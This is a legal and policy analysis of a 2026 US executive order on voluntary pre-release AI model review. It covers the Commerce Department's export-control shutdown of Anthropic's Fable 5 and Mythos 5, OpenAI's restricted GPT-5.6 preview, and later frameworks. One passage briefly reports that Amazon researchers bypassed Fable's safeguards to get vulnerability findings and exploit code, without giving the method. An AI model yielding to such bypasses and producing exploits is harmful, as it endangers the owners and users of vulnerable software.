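The administration began planning a review system after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In early May, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, examined whether any law would let the President force developers to take part. They considered the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, and thought none was a sound basis. President Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require AI testing, but its main purpose is to secure supplies for national defence. Ball and Frazier proposed that developers volunteer new models for testing by CAISI two or three weeks before release, and argued that a voluntary scheme was the most likely way to avoid a mandatory one. They did not list the export-control statute,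 which the Commerce Department used five weeks later.

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary scheme in section 3.

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the test.
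3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days, as Fenwick notes. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days.

Section 3(c) says that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Section 5 adds two provisions that appear in most executive orders. One preserves the authority agencies already have by law, and the other says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

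Section 3(c) states only that section 3 is not the source of any licensing power. It does not cancel any such power the government has from another source. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* paraphrases the clause too broadly, as covering the whole order, and Fenwick also goes too far in reading it as barring the government from making the scheme mandatory.

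### Eighteen days without two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reports that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

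Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Commerce could therefore impose the licence requirement alone, although the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally have had a say in granting Anthropic a licence.

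Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. It adds that CAISI's researchers judged both the original safeguards and the later ones extraordinarily strong. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Kessler said the department had acted on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI makes such assessments. If Anthropic has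 described CAISI's view fairly, the specific flaw was a weak reason for withdrawing a model worldwide, though officials may have had other, secret evidence.

The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. The department had to treat a foreigner's conversation with a model as an export of the model. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code, and that the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department's best reply is probably that a user could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But the same rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code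 with a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department the power it assumed it already had. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services.

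Anthropic complied the same day, so these weaknesses did not help it. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to the department about what they called a significant new application of export controls, according to Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). The first lawsuit came from a customer. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's powers under several statutes. A week later the department lifted the controls, which were most of what the company wanted a court to undo.

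Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. A letter of 26 June let Anthropic give Mythos, but not Fable, to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June a second letter ended the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that this letter cited several commitments by Anthropic, including promises to report security risks and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The department could impose the requirement again if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

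Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but causes more refusals of harmless requests from programmers. It promised to give officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign staff to help them test it. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it would probably have offered some of this anyway. But after 30 June it could not withdraw from talks about a future release without risking the return of export controls on Fable and Mythos.

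### The launch of GPT-5.6

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress that the company had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the rollout. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) treats this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

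OpenAI agreed to the government's request. On 26 June, the day of the first letter easing Anthropic's controls, it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and received feedback, but could not say how the officials decided. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to this kind of process as a long-term default but called it "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The theory section's waiting inequality describes a similar judgment, in which a firm accepts a short delay because it fears a longer interruption. OpenAI also wrote that it had chosen a phased release partly because of uncertainty about the model's cyber abilities, so the government's request may not explain the whole delay.

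CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order, which Axios summarised as barring mandatory licensing.

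Kessler gave a sterner account of the voluntary scheme at the House hearing in July. When Rep. Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. This is the best evidence that the export controls and the voluntary scheme worked together, because an official responsible for the controls had publicly told developers that they could face those controls if they declined to volunteer.

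### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. On Monday 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Several companies reviewed a draft at the White House the next day, and those that attended agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but The Next Web notes that the framework is not, so the administration chose to withhold it.

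Outsiders know about its contents only from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios in August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks but does not clearly define "state of the art". The order had referred only to cyber capabilities. If the report is accurate, officials may have widened the scheme in two months without a vote or a public draft.

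The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Its own construction clause provides that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion conflicts with the theory that officials should most want to delay releases that can't be reversed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to Axios that the administration fears an oligopoly of closed developers more than competition from Chinese models. The exclusion also lets a company avoid the review altogether by publishing its model's weights. But a small developer that has not seen the framework would have to rely on news reports of a clause meant to protect it.

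The order's 30-day limit is also imprecise. Tech Policy Press complains that the GPT-5.6 episode left open when the period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out, and proposes that the developer should then be free to release. The order also puts no limit on the partner phase. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and then ran a limited preview for another 13, as OpenAI did, the public would wait 43 days without anyone exceeding the order's limit.

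On 29 September AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a broader set of voluntary commitments, with the President. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, discusses a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and some of the leading companies. Londono, who had earlier complained that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, calls the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

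Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These terms fall short of licensing because they concern how companies manage risk, not when they may release a model. They could move closer to licensing if officials began to ask for a clean audit before a launch. A company that wanted to refuse would again have to consider what else the government could do to it.

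### Why the clause did not bind

Section 3(c) had four weaknesses of unequal importance: it covered only one section of the order, it was not a statute, it gave nobody a remedy, and the power officials used came from another law.

The clause's narrow scope and the existence of a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act, mattered most for Anthropic. Even if Congress had enacted section 3(c) word for word and added a right to sue, the government could have answered that it sent its letter under that Act.

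Broadening section 3(c) alone would not have solved the problem. If it had said that nothing "in this order" authorised licensing, the letter would still have rested on the export statute. If it had forbidden every agency to require a licence for an AI model, it would have conflicted with the part of section 5 that preserves agencies' existing authority, so the drafters would have had to change that part too.

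A President can order a department not to use a power that Congress has given it, and departments usually obey. President Trump could therefore have used an order to keep Commerce from applying export controls to AI models. But such an order lasts only as long as the President wants it to, and the President also supervises the official most likely to violate it. Changing a statute would at least have required Congress's agreement.

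The lack of a remedy probably made little difference to Anthropic. It did not sue under the export laws either, though it seems to have had a respectable argument there. It was negotiating with the government for the return of its main product, which gave it good reason not to sue.

None of the four weaknesses explains OpenAI's delay, because the officials who called OpenAI made a request. A clause about mandatory requirements does not apply to requests, however well Congress or the President drafts it.

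| What officials did | Legal basis | Risk to a company that refused | Does section 3(c) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required licences for Fable and Mythos | Export-control law | Civil and criminal penalties | No, because the power comes from another law |
| Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None needed for a request | None stated, but a competitor's models were under export controls | No, because a request is not a requirement |
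| Set up the August framework | Section 3 of the order | None stated in the order, though Kessler mentioned his bureau's "tools" | Yes, but the framework is voluntary on its face |

The clause applies only to the one arrangement that officials already describe as voluntary. An exclusivity clause like the one in the FRONTIER Act would cover the export controls, at least if officials had imposed them because of a catastrophic risk. It would do little about the phone call to OpenAI unless Congress also required officials to record such contacts.

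### What the clause achieved

Section 3(c) added almost no legal limit, because courts would probably have blocked a permit scheme that no statute authorized anyway, as Just Security argues.

The clause had some political effect. When the "green light" story appeared, the White House pointed to the order and denied having the power to approve models. A developer that wanted to release a model over officials' objections could quote that denial, and an official who later announced a formal approval process would have to explain the change. The Center for American Progress also calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the clause. That charge is legally weak, because the export controls rest on a different statute, but it is fair given what the clause led people to expect.

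The clause may also have influenced the design of the framework, which is voluntary and does not cover open models. This is hard to know because the administration had other reasons to avoid formal licensing, including objections from its own allies. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to the best models departed from the President's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

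### Was it licensing?

In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it, and that these powers together amount to a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of politics, came to the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June. Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball, who had argued for voluntary testing in May, is a senior fellow at the foundation.

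The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that its actions against Anthropic protected national security. The security argument deserves weight, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. But a system is not voluntary if a company must wait for officials' consent, even when the officials have sound security reasons for wanting it to wait.

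"Licensing" also describes two different events in June. Anthropic's case was explicit licensing under export law. From 12 June, a letter required the company to get a license from the Commerce Department before serving foreign users. If the letter was valid, serving them without a license was unlawful. The requirement led to a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans.

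OpenAI's case is the better example of de facto licensing. No law required the company to delay its launch, but it said officials had asked for the limited preview, and the general launch followed further tests and meetings. OpenAI seems to have waited 13 days for officials to be satisfied, partly for reasons of its own. The White House may be right that it never formally approved anything, but that would not rule out licensing in practice.

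Other critics think the order does too little. NYU Stern's centre sees the classified benchmark as the kind of tool a workable mandatory system would need, and regrets that section 3(c) rules out such a system. Bera's question to Kessler reflected a similar concern, that a voluntary scheme depends on every leading developer choosing to join. Anthropic also wants mandatory rules, and on 30 June, the day the controls ended, it called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would go furthest in this direction.

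These critics have a good point about who benefits from informality. A developer facing a mandatory rule can read it, prepare for it and appeal a bad decision. Rep. Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. A developer that receives such a letter learns the rule and the penalty at the same time, and its competitors can only guess whether they will get one too.

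### What remains unknown

In October, Conner wrote that outsiders still did not know who had seen the framework or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders also can't tell how often officials have asked for changes or whether a company has ever refused. Public information therefore doesn't show whether the White House's description or Conner's is accurate. The White House is right if many developers have declined to take part and released their models without trouble, while Conner is right if every developer has waited until officials were satisfied.

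The summer may also have been unusual. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, which might have made officials more willing to act against it. The administration had not finished its framework when GPT-5.6 was ready, so it improvised. A settled process with published time limits might lead to fewer phone calls, or it might make waiting routine.

A statute would not necessarily fail in the same way, because Congress could limit the Commerce Department's use of export law, give developers a right to sue and keep a President from changing the rule alone. Section 3(c) did none of this, so its failure is weak evidence about clauses that do. The more worrying problem for statutes is speed. Legion LegalTech sued eleven days after the shutdown, and the dispute ended a week after that. Even a developer with an excellent claim under a well-drafted law could decide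 that promising what officials want is the quickest way to get its model back. For the claim to affect that decision, Congress would have to provide for a hearing within days.
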